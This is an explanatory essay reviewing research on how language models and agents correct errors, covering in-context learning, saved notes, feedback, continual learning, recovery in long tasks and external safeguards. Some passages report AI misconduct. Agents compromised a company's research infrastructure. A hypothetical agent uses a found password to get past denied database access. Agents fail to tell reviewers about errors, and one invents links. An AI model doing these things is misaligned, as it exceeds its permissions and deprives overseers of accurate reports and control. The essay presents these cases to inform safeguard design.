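In a new conversation with a saved note, only the note carries over from the earlier attempt. If it reads "write dates in this project's exports as year-month-day", the agent can follow it like any other instruction. But the agent might instead have concluded that the date tests are unreliable, and a note recording that conclusion would last just as long.

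In a new conversation without the note, the agent has no record of the error, so it is as likely to write 04/03/2026 as it was before the first failure. It may still get the date right, perhaps because it looks at the project's older code, but not because of the earlier failure.

Finally, a developer might train the model on the corrected export and delete both the conversation and the note. The lesson is then in the weights and affects every conversation with that copy of the model, including those with customers who want the day first.

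### How earlier text changes later predictions

An agent that uses the old conversation or the note relies on *in-context learning*, in which a model with fixed weights does a task better because of examples or other information in its context.

The simplest known mechanism is the induction head. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's score. If the context contains "due: 2026" and the agent writes "due:" again, the head promotes "2026". This also works on random sequences, so it doesn't depend on information about dates. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the first detailed case that such heads are the main source of in-context learning.

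In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task the examples share. To find these heads, they gave a model ten examples with the answers shuffled, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples of the same task. If the right answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

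They tested 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on new cases. In models above a billion weights, removing induction heads, while sparing those that also ranked high as function-vector heads, reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The earlier research had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure induction heads mattered more, at least in models above 345 million weights. So the two studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Copying helps a model continue a long text, but applying a rule to a new case seems to depend on a representation of the task.

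The examples in these experiments were all correct answers. After a failed test, an agent's context contains a wrong attempt, an error message and a fix, and we don't know whether the same heads pick out the lesson from those.

### The dispute over gradient descent

Training changes a model's weights by *gradient descent*, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. According to *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), a transformer can do something equivalent in its forward pass.

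A one-weight model shows the idea. It predicts y = wx, starts with w = 0, and gets one example in which x is 2 and y is 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

new w = 0 − 0.1 × (0 × 2 − 6) × 2 = 1.2

For a new input of 3, the model now predicts 3.6. If y is always three times x, the right answer is 9, so one step has moved the prediction part of the way there. A simplified attention head can produce the same number without changing w. It multiplies the new input by the earlier one (3 × 2 = 6), then by the earlier answer (6 × 6 = 36), and scales the result by 0.1 to get 3.6.

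Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that real language models work this way. One published construction requires some weight matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. The supporting experiments also trained transformers on sequences of such problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Finally, plain gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions. This last objection applies less clearly to variants that take one example at a time, since they do depend on order. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

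A later argument avoids assumptions about how the model was trained. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare what an MLP receives with and without some context. Let a be the attention output without the context, δ the amount the context adds, and W the MLP's first weight matrix. The model computes W(a + δ). It would get the same result without the context if its weights changed by

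ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers, let W = 2, a = 3 and δ = 1. The result with the context is 2 × 4 = 8. The formula changes W by 2 × 1 × 3 / 9 = 2/3, and (2 + 2/3) × 3 is also 8.

But the model never makes this change, and the required change depends on the token being processed. If a is 6 at another position and δ is still 1, the required change is 1/3 instead of 2/3. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to complete models of current design, but it also doesn't give a single update that could replace the context for every query. Dherin and colleagues also concede that their link to gradient descent is partly algebra, since any series of additions to a weight can be written in that form.

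Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied a case closer to learning from errors, in which the prompt contains earlier attempts and their scores. They show that attention can weight the attempts by score, much as reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded outputs, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. A 2026 review, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, calls the wider hypothesis that each layer performs one step of gradient descent "still-debated". Whether it is true makes no practical difference for the agent with the wrong date, because the effect ends once the software removes the text.

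### Retrying with written reflections

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that lets an agent retry a task with notes on why it failed. The agent makes an attempt, an evaluator judges it, and a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The software adds this reflection to the context for the next attempt, keeping only the last one to three reflections, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

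Reflexion had agents write a reflection on a failed attempt before trying again, and tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as text, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. A simple rule triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. An agent based on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that could retry but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds, so the gain didn't come from retrying alone.

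Reflections also helped on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several Wikipedia articles to answer. They raised accuracy by 8 percentage points beyond what the agent gained from seeing its previous attempt. But the HotpotQA evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent retried only when it was wrong. Huang and colleagues criticised studies of self-correction for using the answer key in this way.

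In all these tests, the agent repeats a task it has already failed, from the same starting point. A reflection that the spatula isn't in the first drawer helps on the next attempt but wouldn't help in another kitchen. In the date example, a test like this would show whether the agent can fix the invoice export, but not whether it gets the deliveries right.

### Notes that have to work on new tasks

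Later systems try to save lessons that apply more widely. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes one that extracts general strategies from both successful and failed attempts and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. But in *Evo-Memory* (2025), simpler memory methods performed clearly worse when they stored failures alongside successes without filtering them.

Some results on new tasks are encouraging. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a memory built from failures on 16 tasks, with proposed changes screened on 12 others. The memory raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. The gain depended on the same kind of failure occurring in the new tasks. On airline bookings, the agent already succeeded 73% to 81% of the time, so there was little left for the memory to repair. *DAEDALUS* (2026) builds its memory from practice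 tasks generated by the system itself and reports gains of 15.9, 10.0 and 4.3 points on three sets of agent tasks.

The useful part of a memory is often a working habit. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) attributes only 5.5% of the gains to algorithmic strategies when coding agents carried notes from one kind of programming to another. Much of the rest came from habits such as making small edits and writing a check when no official test exists. GPT-5 sorted the successes into categories, so the percentage depends on its judgement. In an example from *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent had to find a fact about the number 42, some learning resources and a usage example for a word. Without memory, it ran one broad search for tools, found only a dictionary, and invented plausible links for the resources. With memory, it searched separately for each part and found tools for all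 three.

The least favourable results come from agents that have only their failures to learn from. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in four environments with three ways of storing lessons, including ReasoningBank. They gave each model tasks it had already failed three times. The agents started with no notes, could update their notes only after failures, and were never shown the grader's judgments. After each update, the agent retried the failed tasks once. The researchers also tested the stored lessons on tasks the agent had never seen.

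The notes helped fix some old failures but seldom helped with new tasks. On a web forum, one Qwen3.5 model recovered 11.1% of its failed tasks, while its success on unseen ones fell from 15 of 27 (55.6%) to 13 (48.1%). That drop could be chance, but most other combinations on the web tasks also finished no higher than they began. One of the exceptions was another Qwen model, whose online shopping score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 out of 100 with a method that accepts a new lesson only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. Extending the household tasks to 800 failures did not produce lasting gains.

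### Wrong lessons

Many of the saved lessons were wrong. Zhao and colleagues had people compare each one with the failed attempt behind it. For Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on household tasks, 46.5% of updates gave the wrong cause for the failure, and 41.3% recorded something that had contributed to the failure as a success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a different method of storing lessons, the figures were 31.0% and 21.2%.

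In one case, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers and found the statue on the first shelf, but left it there and kept searching for the lamp until it ran out of steps. The resulting note praised the agent for searching every drawer and shelf in order and recommended doing the same in future.

When the researchers kept only notes that people had verified, agents recovered slightly more of their old failures in all five combinations tested. On unseen tasks, however, four of the five still did no better than with no notes. The verified notes were true but tied to the details of the original task. For example, a note might say to change line 40 of the invoice export, when the useful lesson is the project's date format.

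Telling the agents how the grader had judged them helped a little, as did letting them investigate a failure. Learning from successful attempts helped much more. A success shows a whole sequence of steps that works, while a failure may rule out only one of many wrong sequences. But the successes came from tasks the model could already solve reliably, so the two groups of agents learned from different tasks as well as different outcomes. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same tasks and vary only which attempts they could learn from.

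### When the feedback is right and the answer stays wrong

An agent that misdiagnoses its failures should do better if someone else explains them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions with and without a user's comment on what is wrong. On answers with deliberately introduced faults, the comment raised the repair success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one.

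*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much good feedback can improve a model's answers. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback based on the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. The software hid the correct answer if it appeared in the feedback. The model could try up to ten times, with access to all its earlier attempts.

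Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best remained 15 to 25 points short of what they could have reached on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That target excludes errors caused by poor feedback, so the gaps are meant to measure failure to use good feedback. The models fell short even though the procedure stopped at the first right answer, which meant that accuracy could not fall from one round to the next.

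Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, still made after ten rounds. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to resistance to clear feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to an option they had just been told was wrong. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried helped, but did not fully solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between this resistance and the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps or how familiar the subject was, and the cause remains unknown.

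Feedback in words can be vague even when it is based on the right answer. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this by using tasks that a program can check completely. Some tasks required a text of an exact length that kept certain words. Others required words in particular places, or a set number of sentences along with other rules. After each draft, the program listed everything that was still wrong, such as how many words were missing. The 19 models could revise up to eight times, and each type of task had 480 cases.

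| Model | Exact length | Words in set places | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The strongest models of 2026 use exact feedback almost perfectly, so not all language models lack this skill. Among the other models, size is a poor predictor of it. Llama 3.1 8B did better than a Qwen model four times as large. Llama also finished at least 42 points ahead of three other small models when all four started from identical drafts, so its lead doesn't come from better first attempts. However, these tasks require careful editing and no new knowledge, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would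 use feedback as well on a hard science question.

In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced at least one draft identical to an earlier one. To test whether the record of old drafts was responsible, the researchers took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted everything except the task, the current draft and its feedback. On the length tasks, the share of runs that stopped repeating rose by 42 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose only to 21.7% and 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the record sometimes made repetition more likely. Keeping failed attempts in the context can therefore lead a model to repeat them, but deleting them doesn't reliably fix the problem.

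### Changing the weights after release

Notes and feedback work only while they are in the context. *Test-time training* instead updates the model's weights using the current input or related examples before the model answers, and usually discards the change afterwards. Niu and colleagues did this when they trained small models on a few examples and reset them before each new case. If the software discards the update after the invoice export, the update won't help the agent with the deliveries in a new conversation.

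*Continual learning* keeps the changes and adds to them as new tasks arrive. Its main difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages older skills because many skills share the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, both 1, and multiplies each by an input before adding the results. For an old task with inputs (1, 1), it correctly gives 2. A new task has inputs (1, 0) and the right answer 3. Training on the new task alone changes only the first weight, because the second has an input of zero. The weights become 3 and 1, and the old task now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training can reach them if old examples stay in the training set, a method called *replay*.

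Real models have far more weights, but they forget too. Gemma 2 9B lost most of its skill at school mathematics when Rivera and Africa trained it to report inserted concepts. Editing single facts carries a similar risk. *Feedback Friction* summarises earlier work in which the first few edits succeeded but later ones damaged the model's answers to unrelated questions.

One way to limit the damage is to freeze the original weights and train an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that the software can switch on or off. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) trained 28 adapters on tasks an agent had failed, taken from the easiest level of GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and research. It then froze the adapters and tested them on 86 unseen tasks from the next level. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, or nine more tasks solved. Giving the original agent a second try raised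 accuracy only to 43%, so repetition doesn't explain most of the gain.

In a smaller test, adapters trained on one type of office task helped the agent solve three of the six tasks it had failed on another type. The reported result leaves out the 18 tasks in that set that the agent had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the adapters would make the agent fail any of them. This matters in deployment because there is often no way to tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail.

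A wrong diagnosis can also do more harm when an agent is trained on its own conclusions. If the agent with the statue had saved its lesson in the weights, it might search every drawer first in every future task. A person can read a bad note and delete it, but can't find a particular lesson by looking through billions of weights. An adapter is easier to remove as a whole, if someone notices the harm and knows which adapter caused it. Claude Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to the triangle problem, which shows how persistent a wrong lesson can be, though that one came from a faulty answer key before release.

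In-context learning is part of every chat product, and saved notes are also in ordinary use. ChatGPT can carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and coding agents such as Claude Code read a file of project instructions when they start. A user can add the date rule to such a file after one failed test. Systems that automatically choose what to learn from each failure are less established, as is training an adapter after each failure. The evidence for both comes mainly from benchmark experiments like those above. Developers of large models usually change the weights by training and releasing a new version, so one user's failed date test affects the model at most as a tiny part of a much larger training set.

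## Recovery from errors in long tasks

An agent whose weights stay fixed can still complete a long task if it repairs its errors along the way. Suppose it makes an error at each step with probability e, repairs a share r of its errors, and fails if even one error remains. The chance of a lasting error at any step is then e(1 − r). If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is

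success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps completes a 200-step task 13% of the time if it repairs none of its errors, 67% if it repairs 80% of them, and 90% if it repairs 95%. Repairing 80% of errors raises the success rate as much as making 80% fewer errors.

Agents that repair their errors can also manage longer tasks. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nothing has less than a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. If it repaired 80% of its errors, its chance of success would not fall below 50% until the task reached 347 steps.

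### When errors depend on each other

Errors are rarely independent. If an agent has misread a project's date format and writes 40 files, it makes the same mistake 40 times, and whatever kept it from noticing the first will probably keep it from noticing the rest. A later step can also produce a wrong result because it builds on an earlier error, even if checking that step by itself would reveal nothing wrong. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) calls this a *cascade error*.

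Some actions can't be undone. If 10% of errors involve such actions, r can't exceed 0.9, and the success rate in the 200-step example can't exceed 82%, however good the agent is at noticing mistakes.

Errors also tend to follow other errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult edits fail more often, which probably explains part of this gap. But a comparison that held the model and task fixed still found that a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous one was.

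If e and r are fixed, the formula implies that the success rate falls by the same proportion with each additional hour of work. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents follow this pattern, with time measured by how long a task takes a person. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Later analyses found a slower decline, and Ord withdrew the hypothesis, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts.

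A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve as an agent that becomes more reliable as a task goes on. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of work 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50% for one hour and 41% for two, although its hourly risk of failure stays constant within each task. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to run the same task many times.

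### Past errors in the context

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how earlier errors affect later steps, using a task that requires almost no skill. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Five of seven open models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

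Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation grew. To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

The models were less accurate when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger models did better on long tasks, and those with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was error-free, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. In-context learning may explain this, since a model that picks up a task from good examples can also pick up a pattern of mistakes.

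Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the self-conditioning effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made these models less inclined to continue the pattern of earlier text. Another possibility is that each turn starts afresh because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. A model can resist self-conditioning without recovering from its errors. If it correctly adds 12 to a wrong total, it gets full marks for the turn, but the total remains wrong.

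Asking models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context. Qwen3's reasoning models often made mistakes in the checks. Showing models only the most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only because the running total contains everything needed for the next turn.

The researchers also reviewed annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates show that agents often repeat or build on mistakes, but not how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without earlier errors in their history.

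### Newer models and fresh starts

Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of error in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models by placing failed attempts at a problem in their context. Their new solutions resembled the failed ones, and accuracy fell, most in small open models but also in frontier models. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not remove the bias. This may differ from the Qwen3 result because an old total is of little use for adding the next number, whereas a failed solution to the same problem can look like a good start.

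Ordinary chats show a similar effect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined 729 replies from GPT-5.2 and flagged those in which the model's earlier replies had misled it. The study then replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length and had the model answer again. Every flagged problem disappeared, so the length of the conversation alone can't explain them, though some might have disappeared on any second attempt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes can steer even initially confident models towards wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on individual problems with two earlier mistakes in the context was only moderately correlated with its accuracy without them (rank correlation 0.52).

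An obvious remedy is to delete the failed attempt and start again. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) estimates the benefit for SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. It assumes a success rate of 76.1% for a fresh attempt and 11.3% for one with an earlier failure still in the context. At those rates, an agent would succeed within three attempts 98.6% of the time with fresh starts and 81.2% without, a relative gain of 21%. But the estimate assumes that a task the agent has just failed is no harder than any other. Failed tasks are usually harder than average, so the real gain is probably smaller.

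Deleting a failed attempt also deletes any useful error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models repeat a failed tool call because of the wording of the call, not the error message. It therefore proposes blocking exact repeats of the call, so the message can stay.

A fresh start also leaves any changed files or settings as they are. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that removing the record of an error does harm if the damage has not been undone.

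### Agents that start from a mistake

Researchers can measure recovery directly by starting an agent in the middle of a failed task. *Recovery-Bench* does this with the environments and action histories of failed runs. Models ranked differently than they did from a clean start, and GPT-5 did comparatively better. Letta (2025), the company behind the benchmark, found that agents did worst when they received the full action history.

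Three larger studies also use errors that agents made themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in recordings of agents doing desktop and web tasks and followed what happened next. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) located the decision that caused each of 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks, then had agents resume from that point, or up to 25 steps later, without a warning. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) had 12 models take over immediately after an error that had changed something, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line.

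| Study | Errors tested | What counts as recovery | Best result without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Errors of any size in recorded runs | The agent resolves that error | 65.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop tasks) |
| Hu and colleagues | Errors that caused a run to fail | The agent completes the whole task in at least one of three tries | 25.5% (GPT 5.5) |
| Dokme and colleagues | Errors that left something to repair | The agent fixes the error, completes the task and, if there is a user, reports the error | 16% (GPT-6.1-sol) |

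The rates differ largely because the studies count different kinds of errors. Many errors in the recordings were small, such as typing an airport into the browser's address bar, and agents fixed half of the errors they recovered from within two or three steps. Hu and colleagues kept only errors that the original agent had never undone, which excluded the easy cases. The errors in *SecondChance* were often hard to spot because the tools had reported success.

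The recovery rate from Duan and colleagues is the closest match to r in the formula. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate and a 1% error rate, about half of 200-step runs would succeed. This calculation has limits, because an agent can repair all its errors and still be unable to do the task, and some errors don't affect the result. In the recordings, agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every recorded error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Under the formula, every run in the first group would succeed and all the others would fail.

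After fixing an error, agents recovered from 76.0% of similar errors later in the same run, but from only 47.5% of different ones. They may have learned from the earlier fix in their context. The similar errors may also have been easier, because a type of error that an agent has fixed once is likely to be an easy one.

Knowing they had made an error helped agents little. In Hu and colleagues' tests, agents recognised the error at most 44.0% of the time. They completed 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised it and 12.2% of those in which they didn't. In *SecondChance*, telling models that they had made an error, or which action was wrong, left the average correction rate at about 2%. Describing the error and explaining how to repair it raised the rate to 11%. GPT-6.1-sol benefited more, with complete recoveries rising from 16% to 27%.

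Some errors in *SecondChance* had no possible repair, and for many others Dokme and colleagues didn't know whether one existed. But even when they had confirmed that a repair existed and supplied instructions, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries in the two environments where it ran. The models were mostly continuing someone else's work, so they may repair their own errors at different rates.

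An error is harder to repair when its first visible sign comes late. In the failures that Hu and colleagues studied, that sign came a median of 17 steps after the cause. In 60% of the cases where a sign appeared at all, it came only at the final step. Most of the causes were poor planning or misread information rather than a wrong click, so there was often no error message to react to.

Training can improve recovery somewhat. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 8,577 examples of agents recovering from real failures, which raised the share of errors it recognised from 19.9% to 35.2%. The same amount of training on successful runs raised that share only to 23.6%. But full recoveries remained rare, rising from 1.2% to 4.7% when the model took over right after the error.

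Coding agents may recover more easily because many of their errors produce a message. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports an average of 2.09 errors in successful tasks and 2.71 in failed ones. Agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful tasks. This figure comes from a company that sells AI data and evaluation services, and it is high partly because a task with a serious unrepaired error is unlikely to pass.

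The choice of measure can also hide poor recovery. Some benchmarks check whether repeated tests agree on the best next action, but the tests also agree perfectly if every action fails. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% can produce the same agreement as two with rates of 20% and 10%.

### Agents working with people

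Outside benchmarks, a person can often step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded the undetermined ones. An intervention doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake, since the researcher may have changed the plan.

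The figure still shows why a supervised agent's success rate is a poor guide to how it would do alone. Suppose an agent repairs 60% of its errors and a researcher repairs half of the rest. Together they repair 80%, and 67% of the 200-step runs in the earlier example succeed, compared with 45% without the researcher.

OpenAI also reports a far more serious failure, discovered in July 2026, in which agents compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. Its account doesn't say whether any agents had stopped on their own.

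When an agent keeps trying after being blocked, it can make a new error that looks like recovery. Suppose an agent is told it isn't allowed to open a database. It finds a colleague's password in a file, logs in and completes the task. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would treat this as a recovery, but the agent's actual error was using the password, and it never corrected that.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find another way to complete a task when tools fail for reasons beyond their control. Finding another way is useful when a server is down, but it may be the wrong response when a tool has refused access. Training that rewards only task completion could encourage workarounds in both cases, so a measure of recovery also needs to check whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

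### Safeguards that don't rely on the agent

A developer can reduce the harm from errors even if the agent never notices them. The simplest safeguard is a test that compares the result with a fixed requirement, but it misses whatever its designer didn't think to check. In one *SecondChance* environment, which simulates personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's tests still contained the original error. Some had left a duplicate payment in place. Hu and colleagues tested their own checks by changing values partway through a task, and they accepted tasks whose checks caught only half of the changes.

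An independent checker, possibly another model, can look for problems that no test covers. It may still make the same mistakes as the agent, just as models chose the same wrong answers about Colombian law. Duan and colleagues built a checker that predicts whether the agent will repair an error when one occurs. Depending on the agent, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that went unrepaired. In real use it would probably miss more, because the researchers had already located the errors for it.

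Checkpoints are saved copies that allow software to return to an earlier state. Someone has to notice the problem and choose a copy from before the mistake, which may mean discarding many steps of good work. The software also has to restore the agent's record and its environment together, or the agent may work from a record that no longer matches its files. Restoring a checkpoint can't undo effects outside the saved environment, such as an email that someone has already read.

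Developers can make more actions reversible, for example by having an agent save drafts instead of sending them, or move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them. This allows more time for a repair but doesn't detect errors. Dokme and colleagues analysed 30 runs step by step and found 14 errors that were still repairable at the end. For nine others, they could pinpoint when repair became impossible, and it was always at the erroneous action itself, so only a check before the action could have prevented the damage.

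A person can provide that check and also judge whether an action is within the agent's permissions. But the agent may not tell the reviewer about an error. On the customer-service tasks in *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol told the simulated user about the error in 74% of runs without a repair plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Reviewers also have limited time. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, so its staff could not have followed every step. Human review is therefore most valuable just before an agent takes an irreversible action.

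## Fixed correction and learning compared across the cases

Tests, checkpoints and human reviewers protect a long task, and all of them are outside the agent. When we ask the same four questions about every case, we find that most changes that persist after an error also come from outside the model.

| Case | What went wrong | What triggered the change | What carried it | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
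| Ablated attention heads | A researcher overwrote a component's output | The missing output, with no check of the answer | Activations | Nothing |
| Damaged prompt | Parts of the input were missing or wrong | Unknown; the intact parts may have been enough | Activations | Nothing |
| Replaced rhyme | Researchers suppressed or replaced the planned word | Another candidate became the strongest | Activations, then text | The finished line |
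| False paper title | A familiar name switched off the default refusal | Researchers suppressed the misfiring features | Activations | Nothing |
| Late refusal | Haiku began to answer a harmful request | Its own restatement of the request, then a new sentence | Text and activations | The refusal, within that conversation |
| Steered answer | Steering pushed the answer off topic | Off-topic text, perhaps with an internal signal | Text and activations | The new attempt, within that conversation |
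| Reasoning trace | A step was wrong | Often the wrong step, sometimes habit | Text and activations | The corrected step, while it stays in the context |
| Answer checked on request | The first answer was wrong | The user's request | Text and activations | The revised answer, within that conversation |
| Retry with a record | An attempt failed | A test result or other feedback | Text, saved notes or an adapter | The note or adapter, while someone keeps it |
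| Long task | An agent made an error partway through | An error message or a visible consequence | Text, files and settings | The repaired files |
| Training on errors | The model gave a wrong answer during training | A reward or a known correct answer | Weights | The changed weights |

A correction affected later conversations only where a person or a program had stored something, such as a note, a file, an adapter or new weights.

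The evidence that an error caused the change is strongest when the error is in the text, as in the tests of OLMo-3 with planted arithmetic errors. When a correction stays within the activations, normalisation or a second-best rhyme can produce it without any sign of an error. This contrast is partly due to the available tools, because changing one number in a text is easy, but nobody has an equally clean way to make an activation "wrong" without changing anything else. Models could therefore detect errors silently more often than these experiments suggest.

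### The argument from fixed weights

A sceptic could accept every entry in the table and still deny that any of the cases, apart from training, is self-correction. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use.
2. A fixed mechanism only runs.
3. A mechanism that only runs doesn't correct itself.

The claim about the weights is true of every case except adapters and test-time training. But the output also depends on the text, which changes as soon as the model writes 398.

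Determinism, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output, can't be what separates fixed correction, which "only runs", from learning. In the one-weight model that predicts y = wx, a step of gradient descent moved w from 0 to 1.2, and repeating that step would always give the same result, even though it is learning. A language model with fixed weights often behaves randomly, because the software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Someone who asks for 17 times 24 in two separate conversations may get 398 and then 408, although the model has learned nothing in between.

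If "only runs" just means that the mechanism doesn't change, then by definition any fixed mechanism "only runs". The whole argument then depends on whether an unchanging mechanism can correct itself.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when the room reaches 20. It corrects the temperature all winter without learning anything. If the radiator stays hot for a while after the heating goes off, the room climbs to 21, and the thermostat repeats this error every day. A more elaborate thermostat could record the extra degree and switch off at 19 the next day. It would then be learning from its error, even though it is as deterministic as the first.

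A sceptic can fairly reply that a thermostat corrects the room and not itself. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a sensor that reads two degrees too high, it will hold the room at 18 and cannot detect the error. A language model is in between. When it retracts 398, it corrects its own output, but the tendency that produced 398 remains in its weights. Claude Opus 4.6 was like the thermostat with the bad sensor when it rejected the answer 48 several times and kept writing it.

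So the argument works if "itself" means the model's weights, at least where nobody trains the model, but it fails if "itself" means the model's output, because a fixed mechanism can revise its own output.

### Learning to correct and learning from an error

The fixed mechanism is itself a product of learning, which is another reply to the sceptic. Haiku refuses harmful requests because Anthropic trained it to, and OLMo-3 picked up "wait" from reasoning traces. But the model learned this way of correcting from errors in training problems, often in text that another model or a person had written, and it did not learn anything from the wrong sum it is correcting now.

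To find out whether a model has learned a way to correct errors, researchers compare copies of it from before and after training. OLMo-3 clearly learned something by this test, since reinforcement learning made it stop more often after planted errors. To find out whether a model has learned from a particular error, they would compare it with an identical copy that never made the error. If no text carries over and nobody changes the weights, the two copies can differ only by chance, so the comparison isn't worth running.

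### Whose standard makes it an error

A correction fixes an error, and something is an error only by some standard. That standard may come from what the developer wants, what the user asks for, what the training objective rewards, or what the model itself has planned or worked out. These standards usually agree, as they do that the product of 17 and 24 is 408.

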